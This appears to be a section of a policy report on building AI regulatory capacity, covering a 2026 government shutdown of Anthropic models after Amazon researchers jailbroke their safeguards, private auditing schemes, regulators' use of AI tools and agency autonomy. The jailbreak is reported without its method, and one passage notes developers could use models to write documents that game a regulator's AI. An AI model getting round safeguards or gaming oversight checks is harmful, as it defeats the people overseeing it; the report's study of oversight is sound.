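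Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials.

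The next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. That evening, the commerce secretary sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use them. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could do the same things. It added that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process "grounded in technical facts", as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously and could have avoided the order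 by pausing access.

Transformer reported that CAISI was "only peripherally involved" and that a handful of presidential advisers, officials and business leaders fought over the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, disputed part of this. He told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). He also said other departments had not reviewed the order and didn't need to.

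The order of events fits Transformer's account better. The government knew about the release and allowed it, then reversed itself within a day of hearing from Amazon. Kessler didn't describe any finding by CAISI that would explain the change. CAISI's earlier tests may have convinced officials that Mythos was unusually dangerous, which would have made Amazon's report more alarming. The tension between Anthropic and the administration probably mattered too. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, the NSA had been pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out because it distrusted how Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos.

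CAISI's work may have mattered more when the government lifted the controls, although Transformer credits pressure from Bessent and the White House chief of staff. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more harmless requests. The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and removed the remaining controls on 30 June. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, CAISI's own evidence hardly supports the shutdown. But this is Anthropic's summary, and outsiders can't check it because the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

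The shutdown did get the government more access. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to supply staff and computing power for testing them. OpenAI released its next models only to a small group of partners at first, because the government asked it to. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau can limit their models if they don't cooperate. The legal basis for such limits is uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had long held that using software remotely is not an export, and one of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order.

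In June, officials and developers had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four things: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's technique would score very low on the first. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, and even Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, could reproduce the only working attack code in Amazon's report.

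Anthropic designed the scale and the comparison while its own product was at stake, so a government shouldn't simply adopt them. But CAISI could probably have run that comparison itself within a day or two if officials had been required to ask for it before acting.

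## Using private auditors and industry-funded bodies

Even if CAISSI can check one jailbreak quickly, monitoring every frontier developer all year takes far more experts, and governments struggle to pay them. A government can instead let private firms employ them. Companies hire an outside examiner, the state licenses or supervises the examiners, and a small public staff checks a sample of their work. Audits of American companies' accounts have worked roughly this way for decades, and in 2026 several states and the White House chose versions of this system for AI.

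### What it takes to trust a paid examiner

The examiners must be competent and have access to information that a dishonest company would rather hide. Someone other than the examined company should pay them. A public body must also be able to repeat some of their examinations and punish them if the work is bad.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it matters who pays auditors and whether anyone checks their work. The state required factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, worked with the regulator to change the rules for a random half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. Under the old rules, auditors tended to report pollution just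 below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so they couldn't tell which mattered most.

Many auditors would be honest without the threat of a penalty, but the fewer audits a public body can recheck, the larger the penalty it needs to deter the rest. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer pays an auditor $2 million a year and would drop it after a bad report, which would cost the auditor $10 million over five years. If the public body rechecks one audit in ten and catches every softened report it rechecks, the penalty has to exceed $100 million before softening a report loses the auditor money on average. If it rechecks half of them, the penalty only has to exceed $20 million.

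### Who audits the accountants

Until 2002, American accounting firms mostly checked each other. Around the start of that year, weeks after the energy company Enron collapsed, Deloitte gave its rival Arthur Andersen a favourable review. Andersen had approved Enron's misleading accounts. Enron had paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other work besides the audit.

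Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private non-profit body that inspects accounting firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The board's first chairman resigned within weeks, after reporters revealed that he had led the audit committee of a company accused of fraud. But the SEC declared the board ready in April 2003, and the board's staff carried out limited inspections of the four largest firms later that year, starting roughly a year after the statute. The first public reports followed in August 2004.

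The board could move this fast partly because it hired experienced accountants to inspect a familiar kind of work. It was also exempt from government pay scales, and its first members earned $452,000 a year, more than the US president. A compulsory fee on listed companies paid for it, so it didn't depend on annual funding from Congress or on the accounting firms' goodwill.

Inspections seem to improve audits. Some countries long refused to let the board's inspectors in, so Phillip Lamoreaux was able to compare foreign auditors whom the board could inspect with those it couldn't in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016). The auditors it could inspect were more willing to warn that a client might go bankrupt and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. China didn't let the inspectors in until 2022, after Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from American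 stock exchanges.

Two decades of inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US audit regulator, have not made audits reliable. Its inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in 46 percent of the audits reviewed in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. The inspectors pick riskier audits on purpose, so the average audit is probably better. From 2015, people leaving the board for the accounting firm KPMG, and one who hoped to join it, also gave the firm confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review. KPMG paid a $50 million fine in 2019.

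### Brokers who fund their own regulator

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms, which fund it. It dates from a merger in 2007, but its main predecessor started work in 1939. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. Members of the public outnumber industry representatives on its board.

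FINRA has a mixed record. In 2009 a committee of its own directors reviewed how its examiners had missed a fraud of about $7 billion by the financier Allen Stanford. The examiners had received warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005, but FINRA didn't investigate properly, partly because staff doubted that the investments fell under its authority. The SEC's examiners had suspected Stanford since 1997, but the SEC didn't sue him until 2009, so two layers of supervision still failed to stop the fraud early.

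Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA works at all only because it enforces federal securities law under SEC supervision. In 2024 an appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling one brokerage until the SEC had reviewed the decision. Better Markets, a campaign group that favours strict financial regulation, doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that supervision, and expects an AI equivalent without a supervising agency to do worse.

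### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees approve much of the design on its behalf. Boeing set up a unit for this in 2009 under a 2005 rule. Just over 40 FAA staff oversaw the unit, which eventually had about 1,500 people, all on Boeing's payroll.

When Boeing sought approval for the 737 MAX, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans to a unit within Boeing. By November 2016 the unit had 79 of 91. In a survey that year, 39 percent of responding Boeing staff with delegated powers reported possible "undue pressure", and 29 percent feared the consequences of reporting it. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017. In October 2018 and March 2019, two 737 MAXs crashed and killed 346 people, after flight-control software relying on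 a single faulty sensor pushed their noses down. A Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether the software was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. FAA officials didn't fully understand the software because Boeing had made it more powerful during development without properly explaining the change.

Delegation alone probably doesn't explain the 737 MAX crashes. The FAA had delegated work for decades, and no passenger died in an accident on an American airline in the nine years before April 2018. When the MAX was certified, Boeing was in a hurry, the engineers who examined the plane for the FAA depended on Boeing for promotion, and the FAA had delegated most of the work that would have let it notice the problem. Congress now requires the FAA to approve each of these engineers and forbids manufacturers to interfere with them.

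### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have the most developed theory of how to apply private examination to AI. They set it out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), when Clark worked at OpenAI, and again in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would decide what results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It would license private regulators that could show they were able to achieve those results, and AI companies would have to buy services from one of them. The regulators would compete to find cheaper or better methods. The government would measure the results and withdraw licences from regulators that failed.

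Private regulation appeals mainly because legislators would need to know only what they want to prevent, not how to test a model. But for the worst dangers, such as AI-assisted pandemics, the government can't wait for accidents to show which private regulators are careless. It would have to judge their methods directly, which requires the expertise it hoped to get from them.

Competition can also make things worse, since companies may choose the most lenient regulator. Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modelled the incentives mathematically in *Both Eyes Open* (2023) and found that rewarding private regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour is a mistake. Developers learn how closely their regulator looks and behave just well enough to pass, so the regulator has little reason to invest in better methods. The researchers recommend that governments pay regulators by default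 and withhold the money when one misses something it should have found. To do this, a government must be able to discover what the regulator missed.

### What the states have enacted

California came close to creating a regulatory market. Earlier drafts of its Senate Bill 813, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, would have let the attorney general designate private regulators for three years at a time. These regulators would have certified AI models and withdrawn certificates from those that fell short. If a certified model later hurt someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise.

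Legislators dropped the certificates and the legal protection from SB 813 before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. The law requires a state agency to publish, by 1 January 2028, the criteria for becoming an "independent verification organisation". According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), such an organisation may take payment from the company it assesses, but the payment terms cannot depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending organisations over conflicts of interest or poor work.

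No developer has to hire one of these organisations. An audit counts as relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't settle it, so developers gain only modestly from getting one. The original legal protection would have given them a stronger incentive, but it would also have made a lenient certificate very valuable.

A companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, requires a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may audit companies' compliance with California's AI laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws, while a software industry association opposed them because national and international standards are still developing. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), California is the third state with such a framework, after Connecticut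 and Virginia. California did make audits compulsory in one area, child safety, for companies that run companion chatbots.

Illinois is the only state that requires audits of frontier developers. Its law covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor must know about the safety of frontier models and report any way the developer broke the law. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the state. A developer that fails to get an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

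These fines are tiny for such companies, though a published report that describes a violation could embarrass them. The audits are also limited because the law requires developers to follow safety frameworks they write themselves, so auditors will largely check whether a company kept its own promises. Illinois requires the auditors to be competent but, according to Levi and colleagues, its law neither requires a licence nor sets up a body to inspect their work.

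The draft Great American AI Act, which has stalled in Congress, would have CAISSI license and oversee verification organisations and would require every frontier developer to have a licensed auditor, according to Transformer. Developers could still ignore their auditor's recommendations.

### A FINRA for AI

The standards body that Demis Hassabis proposed in July 2026 follows FINRA's example. A single industry-funded organisation would test everyone's models under government supervision, instead of many competing auditors. This would prevent developers from choosing a lenient examiner, but it would also give the industry a single board to influence.

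Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, think a body of this kind reporting to the SEC could be reasonable if its designers get the details right. They compare companies that pay for their own evaluation with the banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 crisis. A board with a majority of public members helps, but those members can develop industry ties over time.

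They would therefore have only neutral funders pay the people who define "safe" and "tested", while AI companies pay for shared testing equipment that any evaluator could use. This would protect the definitions from industry influence, but someone would still have to find the neutral funding.

Unlike FINRA, an AI body would have early access to every leading model, which would make it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Tight security would cost money and might make it harder to hire foreign experts. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy also doubt that allied governments would accept standards from a body that American companies fund.

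In July the White House was reviewing a similar plan that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped to develop. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised Hassabis's proposal, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. By mid-September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body among themselves, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. No such body exists yet. The agreement that Trump and six companies made two weeks later left each company to hire its own auditor.

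### The White House Accord

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Its four layers are technical controls on models, an internal team to monitor them, independent audits, and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, though supposedly "morally binding", and leaves room for a later federal law, according to Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord*.

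On 3 December the companies accepted deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review its compliance. According to a White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways. This is a sensible response to the summer's break-ins.

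But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The companies have promised to hire them at least a month before the minimum standards are due, and each company has its own standards. An auditor could find that a company fully met its standards even if those standards were too low.

According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the accord doesn't define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) adds that, without rules, careful auditors will lose work to cheaper, careless ones. Both writers work for firms that sell audits and could gain from rules that favour established firms, but the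 Gujarat experiment confirmed the same worry for pollution audits.

In September, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture for outside safety evaluations (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*). The two companies had announced a partnership in December 2025 that included training about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Anthropic's models. Accenture may keep its evaluators well away from that business, but it has a reason to want Anthropic to succeed, similar to the reason Enron's auditor had to want Enron to succeed.

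| Scheme | Must developers use an examiner? | Who checks the examiners? | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No, but six companies have promised to | Nobody outside the companies | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
| Illinois | Yes, every year | Nobody licenses them | From 1 January 2028 |
| California | No, except for child safety in companion chatbots | A state agency | Criteria by January 2028, register by January 2029 |
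| Great American AI Act (draft) | Yes | CAISSI | Not passed |
| Hassabis's standards body | Not at first, but later as a condition of release | A federal agency, if it follows FINRA | None |

### Are there enough good auditors?

Private examiners can start quickly. If the accord's signatories meet their deadline, they will have taken three months to hire auditors, while the EU AI Office took about two and a half years to send its first formal questions. A private body can also pay market salaries, which are higher than civil servants' salaries, without a minister having to defend them. METR, which takes no money from frontier developers, has already shown that an outside group can do difficult evaluations.

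Private audit firms need the same scarce experts as governments. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. Otherwise, he told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, some roles go unexamined. If auditing each of ten developers took 15 specialists, the total would be 150 people, more than UK AISI says it has on its technical staff.

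One auditing firm can serve several developers, which reduces the number of people needed. If each audit took four months, the ten audits would need about 50 full-time staff. That seems feasible, but the firms would probably hire some of them from UK AISI, CAISI and the AI Office, leaving fewer people there to check the audits.

The field is so small that almost everyone in it knows each other. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano. Christiano was CAISSI's head of AI safety in July and had joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation by September. METR, which investigated the break-in, replied that he joined after the investigation had ended. Some White House officials and AI executives therefore prefer evaluators with fewer ties to the developers, who might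 be more independent but less able to tell when a developer is wrong. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. American accounting firms have reviewed each other in a similar way, and Deloitte's favourable review of Andersen shows that such reviews can fail.

#### Closeness and independence

Auditors also need to get close to the people they examine. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier developers, with access similar to the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Chiodo agrees that auditors need access to people more than to documents, because a million documents are as useless as none. But he expects evaluators who go to the company's Friday drinks to become reluctant to criticise it. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, called the arrangement a recipe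 for "cultural capture".

An auditing firm could partly address this by moving its staff every few years, as the NRC does with its resident inspectors. Amodei also said that Anthropic could redact sensitive material but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Edwards still expects arguments over redactions to be political and commercial. Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's October assessment support her concern. A public supervisor with the right to read the full version could at least judge whether the redactions were fair.

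#### The public supervisor

Checking a sample of audits takes fewer people than doing them all. If an agency repeated two of ten audits each year, each with a team of 15 working for four months, it would need about ten full-time specialists. Even CAISI might be able to staff that. The specialists would have to be as skilled as the auditors, though, and developers would have to give them the same access.

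The agency would also need to be able to publish its findings. Under an order like the one that stopped CAISSI's publications in June, it could identify a careless auditor but not warn anyone. The accounting board's inspection reports let companies and investors see which firms do poor work.

The FAA's experience suggests that a supervisor should keep doing some examinations itself rather than rely entirely on other people's. When the FAA delegated review of nearly all the plans for the 737 MAX, its own engineers lost track of changes to the aircraft. AI models change much faster than aircraft, so a supervisor that stopped testing them would probably be out of date within a few months.

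If Congress passed a licensing law in mid-2027 and CAISSI moved as fast as the accounting board did, it could inspect its first AI auditors in mid-2028, about six months after Illinois starts to require their audits. But the accounting board inspected a profession that already had written standards and thousands of experienced members. AI auditors will have to agree on what a good audit is while carrying out their first ones.

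## Using AI to do the regulator's work

Ten specialists could check more audits if AI did some of their reading and testing. Public bodies are already trying this. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses of AI at 41 American agencies in 2025, five times as many as in 2023. Part of the rise comes from clearer reporting rules, and some agencies listed ordinary statistics software. Of the uses with a reported status, nearly 60 percent were still pilots or not yet running.

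How much time AI saves a regulator depends mostly on how long its staff need to check the results.

### When checking is cheaper than doing

Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, proposes in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) that agencies shouldn't use AI for a task if checking the output takes as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can easily check an AI model's claim about one court case by reading the case. But to check a claim that a new rule is consistent with all relevant precedent, the lawyer has to repeat most of the research.

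Suppose a task takes an expert *P* hours by hand. With AI, the expert spends *C* hours checking the output, and in a share *e* of cases has to throw it away and start again. The average time is then:

*C* + *eP*

AI saves a regulator time only if checking its work, plus redoing the work it gets wrong, takes less time on average than doing the task without it. If a ten-hour task needs one hour of checking and the AI fails one time in ten, the average falls to two hours. If checking takes nine hours, the average is ten and the agency gains nothing. Even a perfect model would then save only one hour, as long as staff still had to check it. This calculation leaves out mistakes the expert doesn't notice, which Ascher thinks are likely because AI models write so fluently and confidently.

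### Reading company filings

In June 2025 the FDA gave all its staff an AI assistant called Elsa, which summarises reports of side effects, compares drug labels and helps choose which factories to inspect. The commissioner, Marty Makary, claimed tasks that used to take days now took minutes, according to The FDA Group's *FDA Launches Its AI Tool 'Elsa' Ahead of Schedule*. He was promoting the tool, and we can't tell from his claim how long staff spent checking its work.

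Six current or former FDA officials told CNN that Elsa, the agency's AI tool, could summarise meetings but cited studies that didn't exist, as Pharmaceutical Executive (2025) reported. One of them said anything they didn't have time to double-check was "unreliable". But a reviewer who uploaded test reports and asked Elsa questions about them told RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory staff, that it had worked well. That reviewer could check Elsa's answers against the reports.

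FDA officials have said that Elsa can't invent things when it works only from a library of documents (RAPS). This is too optimistic, since a model can still misread a document or leave out something important. But limiting Elsa to known documents makes its answers much quicker to check.

The complaints date from Elsa's first weeks, and models have improved since. In May 2026 the FDA released a fourth version of Elsa and connected it to a platform that combines more than 40 of the agency's data systems. Athni (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, expects this to speed up reviews, but warns that one error could now spread through a whole review and take longer to find. He also worries that reviewers who rarely read the original evidence will lose the skill to judge it.

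*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence on how well AI judges documents under the EU's AI Act. For the study, an AI model wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring. Three people with legal training rated each excerpt from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to comply with one article of the Act, and ten AI models did the same. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the middle human rating on all but seven excerpts. OpenAI's o3 mini was more lenient than the middle human rating on 54 percent of them. When the researchers told another lenient model, GPT-4o, to be harsh, it became less lenient but agreed less with the humans overall.

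One point is a lot on a five-point scale, and the lawyers agreed only moderately with each other. They rated one credit-scoring excerpt 1, 5 and 5. So the right answer isn't always clear, and a regulator would still have to defend its answer in court. The systems were also fictional, so the test can't show whether a model would notice that a company's document was untrue.

AI therefore seems good enough to sort filings but not to decide on them. Staff could read the worst-rated documents first, along with a random sample of the others to find out what the model misses.

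### Drafting rules

In late 2025 the US Department of Transportation showed its staff how Google's Gemini could write regulations. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and a rule could go from idea to White House review in 30 days. He wanted rules that were "good enough", according to notes obtained by ProPublica. The presenter claimed Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work, but one employee recalled that the sample it produced lacked the text of the rule itself.

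Even if the plan worked perfectly, it would save little time, because drafting is a small part of making a rule. If AI had cut the time OSHA needed to propose an average workplace safety standard from 54 months to one, the standard would still have needed another 39 months to become final. And AI couldn't have cut it that far, because most of that time goes to collecting evidence.

AI could also shorten the step from proposal to final rule by summarising public comments, which may number in the thousands. Ascher is unsure whether agencies should allow this. Somebody has to read the comments to confirm that a summary has missed nothing important, and a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a significant comment. He suggests first testing the AI on old rules, where the agency can compare the result with its own analysis. An agency could run these tests now, before it needs the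 tool.

The Department of Government Efficiency, which led the Trump administration's cuts to the civil service, claimed that AI would save 93 percent of the staff hours spent on rulemaking and help to rescind half of all federal regulations by January 2026. The expected surge of proposals didn't arrive, according to Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog.

### Testing models and finding violations

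AI helps a regulator more in finding problems than in showing that there are none. If an AI agent finds a way around a chatbot's safeguards, a human tester can confirm it in minutes by reading the chatbot's answer. A failed search tells the tester only that this agent didn't find one. UK AISI's experts already automate part of this search, so better agents should help them find weaknesses faster.

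Tests of how much a model helps people are harder to automate. Researchers who want to know whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen still rely heavily on human experts. METR asked AI models to design new tests and found that this was difficult for them too.

The same pattern applies to finding companies that break the rules. In an afternoon, an AI model could have read the 32 audits of hiring software in which New York's consumer department found only one problem, and listed suspicious passages for a person to check. But it could not have helped with the hundreds of employers that published no audit, because it would have had nothing to read.

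Officials can do serious harm when they act on automated findings without checking them. The Dutch tax authority, which used an algorithm to select people for checks, wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Brookings notes that the scandal contributed to the fall of the government. The Australian government used an automated scheme to demand money from welfare recipients based on faulty income estimates. Both schemes put the burden of proof on people who couldn't easily defend themselves, though neither used a modern chatbot. A frontier developer has good lawyers, so a false accusation would probably hurt the regulator more than the developer.

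### If companies automate their compliance

Companies could also use AI to obey the rules more cheaply. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O’Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect AI agents to run safety tests, watch for security incidents, write reports and answer regulators' questions. The two lawyers usually disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but they argue that cheaper compliance reduces the disagreement, because there is less reason to delay a rule that costs little to obey.

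The law professor Paul Ohm goes further in *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025), arguing that compliance costs will fall close to zero. O'Keefe and Frazier think more of the cost will remain, because AI can't replace tests that need human participants, guard a data centre or shorten a compulsory six-month wait before a release.

One proposal is an "automatability trigger", a clause that would bring a law into force only once AI can do most of the compliance work. For example, a law could penalise the unauthorised export of models that make it much easier for an amateur to engineer a pathogen. It would take effect a month after the commerce secretary found that an automated test could identify such models for $10,000 or less each, while passing no more than 1 percent of dangerous models and failing no more than 1 percent of harmless ones.

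O'Keefe and Frazier admit that dangerous models may arrive before the test does. Verifying the error limit would also take about 300 dangerous models, for the same statistical reason that ruling out a 1 percent success rate takes about 300 failed attempts. Far fewer than 300 exist, and making more would be dangerous. A trigger might work better for routine duties such as reporting, where examples are plentiful.

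Automated reporting could still help regulators a lot. In LawAI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, O'Keefe and Frazier write that companies commonly file inaccurate or outdated information, and that many agencies can't afford to pursue them. If reports cost almost nothing to produce, a regulator could ask for them weekly instead of yearly. O'Keefe and Frazier would also reward companies that use approved tools, for instance with fewer inspections, but not companies that feed the tools misleading information. Regulators would still need inspections to catch those companies.

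### Adopting AI early without rushing

Lizka Vaintrob of Forethought, a research organisation, argues in *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) that governments shouldn't wait to adopt AI. Vaintrob expects AI to create problems faster than officials can handle them with their present tools, and governments without AI to lose influence to companies that have it. If agencies put off adopting AI, they may have to do it in a hurry after a crisis. By then the models will be more powerful and therefore more dangerous to deploy untested, and there may be fewer suppliers to choose from.

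She therefore wants agencies to adopt AI steadily now, while they have time to train people and correct mistakes. She also recommends simpler purchasing rules, more technical staff and teams of outside experts who could join the government in an emergency. Agencies would have to approve these experts' tools in advance, or security checks would delay their work during the emergency.

The American experience supports her fear of haste, although no crisis forced agencies to hurry. The FDA dismissed about 3,500 people in April 2025, two months before it launched Elsa, though it soon began to rehire some of them. The Department of Transportation had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff, including more than 100 lawyers, when it planned to have AI write rules for the remaining staff to check. According to Brookings, some of the required information on risk management was missing for more than 85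 percent of the high-impact AI systems that agencies were already using in 2025.

Government procedures are slow in other ways. Agencies plan their budgets a year and a half before the financial year begins. At the pace METR has measured since 2023, the length of tasks AI can complete grows about 18-fold over a year and a half. Cloud services and new software need security approval, and major changes can trigger another review. Hiring people who need security clearances takes longer still. An agency that wants to survey the public about a new tool may wait six to nine months for permission.

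But most of these delays apply to the first purchase. The FDA went from Elsa's first version to its fourth in 11 months, and replaced the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini. An agency that gets approval for a platform that lets it swap models can probably stay fairly close to the frontier.

### When the supplier is also the suspect

An AI regulator would buy its AI tools from the companies it oversees. The FDA can buy AI from Google without much conflict because Google doesn't make most of the drugs the FDA reviews. Vaintrob warns that AI companies could use their position as suppliers to evade oversight, and suggests separating the officials who buy AI from those who regulate it.

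A regulator could also lose its AI tools suddenly. When the US government restricted Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, a European agency that relied on them would have had to stop work. Open-weight models would avoid this, since an agency can run them on its own computers and nobody else can switch them off. They lag the frontier by a few months, but that seems acceptable for reading documents, which models from 2025 already did fairly well.

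Companies will usually have better tools than their regulators. A frontier developer can use a model it hasn't released to write a persuasive safety document, or to find wording that the regulator's AI will rate highly. Marino and colleagues mention this kind of gaming as a risk.

A regulator can still check a company's claims, however well written, by demanding the raw test results and repeating a random sample of the tests. The EU can also fine companies for false answers. Checking results this way depends on access, so a body like UK AISI, which has no right to demand anything, can't do it.

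### How far AI stretches a small staff

Suppose the 40 people in the EU AI Office's safety unit spend half their time on reading and testing whose results are easy to check, and AI makes them five times as fast at it. They would then do the work of about 67 people. If AI made that half of their work instant, they would do the work of 80, half of the 160 that Pour Demain recommends. To gain more, the office would have to use AI for judgement as well, such as deciding whether a developer has done enough or which case to take to court.

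Using AI could save regulators years of hiring, and it lets them do more with the same budget. It also makes it faster to run known tests. But it does little to shorten the wait for legal powers, and it can't get a regulator into a company that refuses access or protect officials who reach a conclusion their minister dislikes.

AI may even weaken regulators' position if politicians treat it as a reason to employ fewer of them. In November 2026, 17 months after the FDA launched its AI tool Elsa, the agency still had more than 1,000 unfilled jobs, and the shortage was affecting drug companies (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). The commissioner who championed Elsa and the FDA's chief AI officer had both left by July.

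## How capacity is lost after it has been built

Agencies often lose capacity faster than they build it. The FDA took most of a century to become one of the world's strongest drug regulators, but in late 2026 it couldn't fill its posts. A minister can dismiss a director in a day, and experts who leave for industry may never come back.

### How an agency earns protection

Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who studied the FDA's deadlines, has the best-known account of why some agencies can resist politicians. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), he asked why the US Post Office and the Department of Agriculture gained considerable freedom between 1862 and 1928 while the Department of the Interior gained little. He calls an agency autonomous if it follows its own aims against the preferences of politicians and organised interests, who can't or won't stop it.

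In Carpenter's account, autonomy starts with officials who have ideas of their own and stay long enough to pursue them. They were mostly bureau heads, who often outlasted several cabinet secretaries. They tried small programmes that nobody else could run. In 1896, for example, the Post Office began delivering mail to farmhouses on a few trial routes. Farmers who had the service wanted to keep it, their neighbours petitioned for it, and in 1902 Congress made it permanent.

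Success of this kind gives an agency a reputation, but that reputation protects the agency only if people outside government will defend it. Harvey Wiley, who ran the chemistry bureau that became the FDA, fed preservatives to young volunteers, and newspapers eagerly covered this "poison squad". He also won over women's clubs, state food chemists, doctors and some food manufacturers, so politicians who attacked him risked offending all of these groups.

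The variety of these supporters matters as much as their number. If they all belong to one party, the other party loses little by attacking the agency. If they are all companies that the agency regulates, they may stop supporting it the first time it makes a decision they dislike.

Carpenter's cases come from one country a century ago, and critics could object that it is easy to find a good reputation in any agency that survived. His comparison with the Department of the Interior partly answers this. The FDA's mass dismissals of April 2025 were a harder test, and its reputation and many allies among doctors, patients and drug companies didn't prevent them. Outside support seems to make an attack riskier for politicians without ruling it out.

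### Tax authorities that faded

From the 1980s, many African governments, strongly encouraged by donors, moved tax collection from their finance ministries to semi-autonomous authorities with their own boards, hiring rules and pay scales. They hoped to keep politicians out of tax collection and pay staff enough to refuse bribes.

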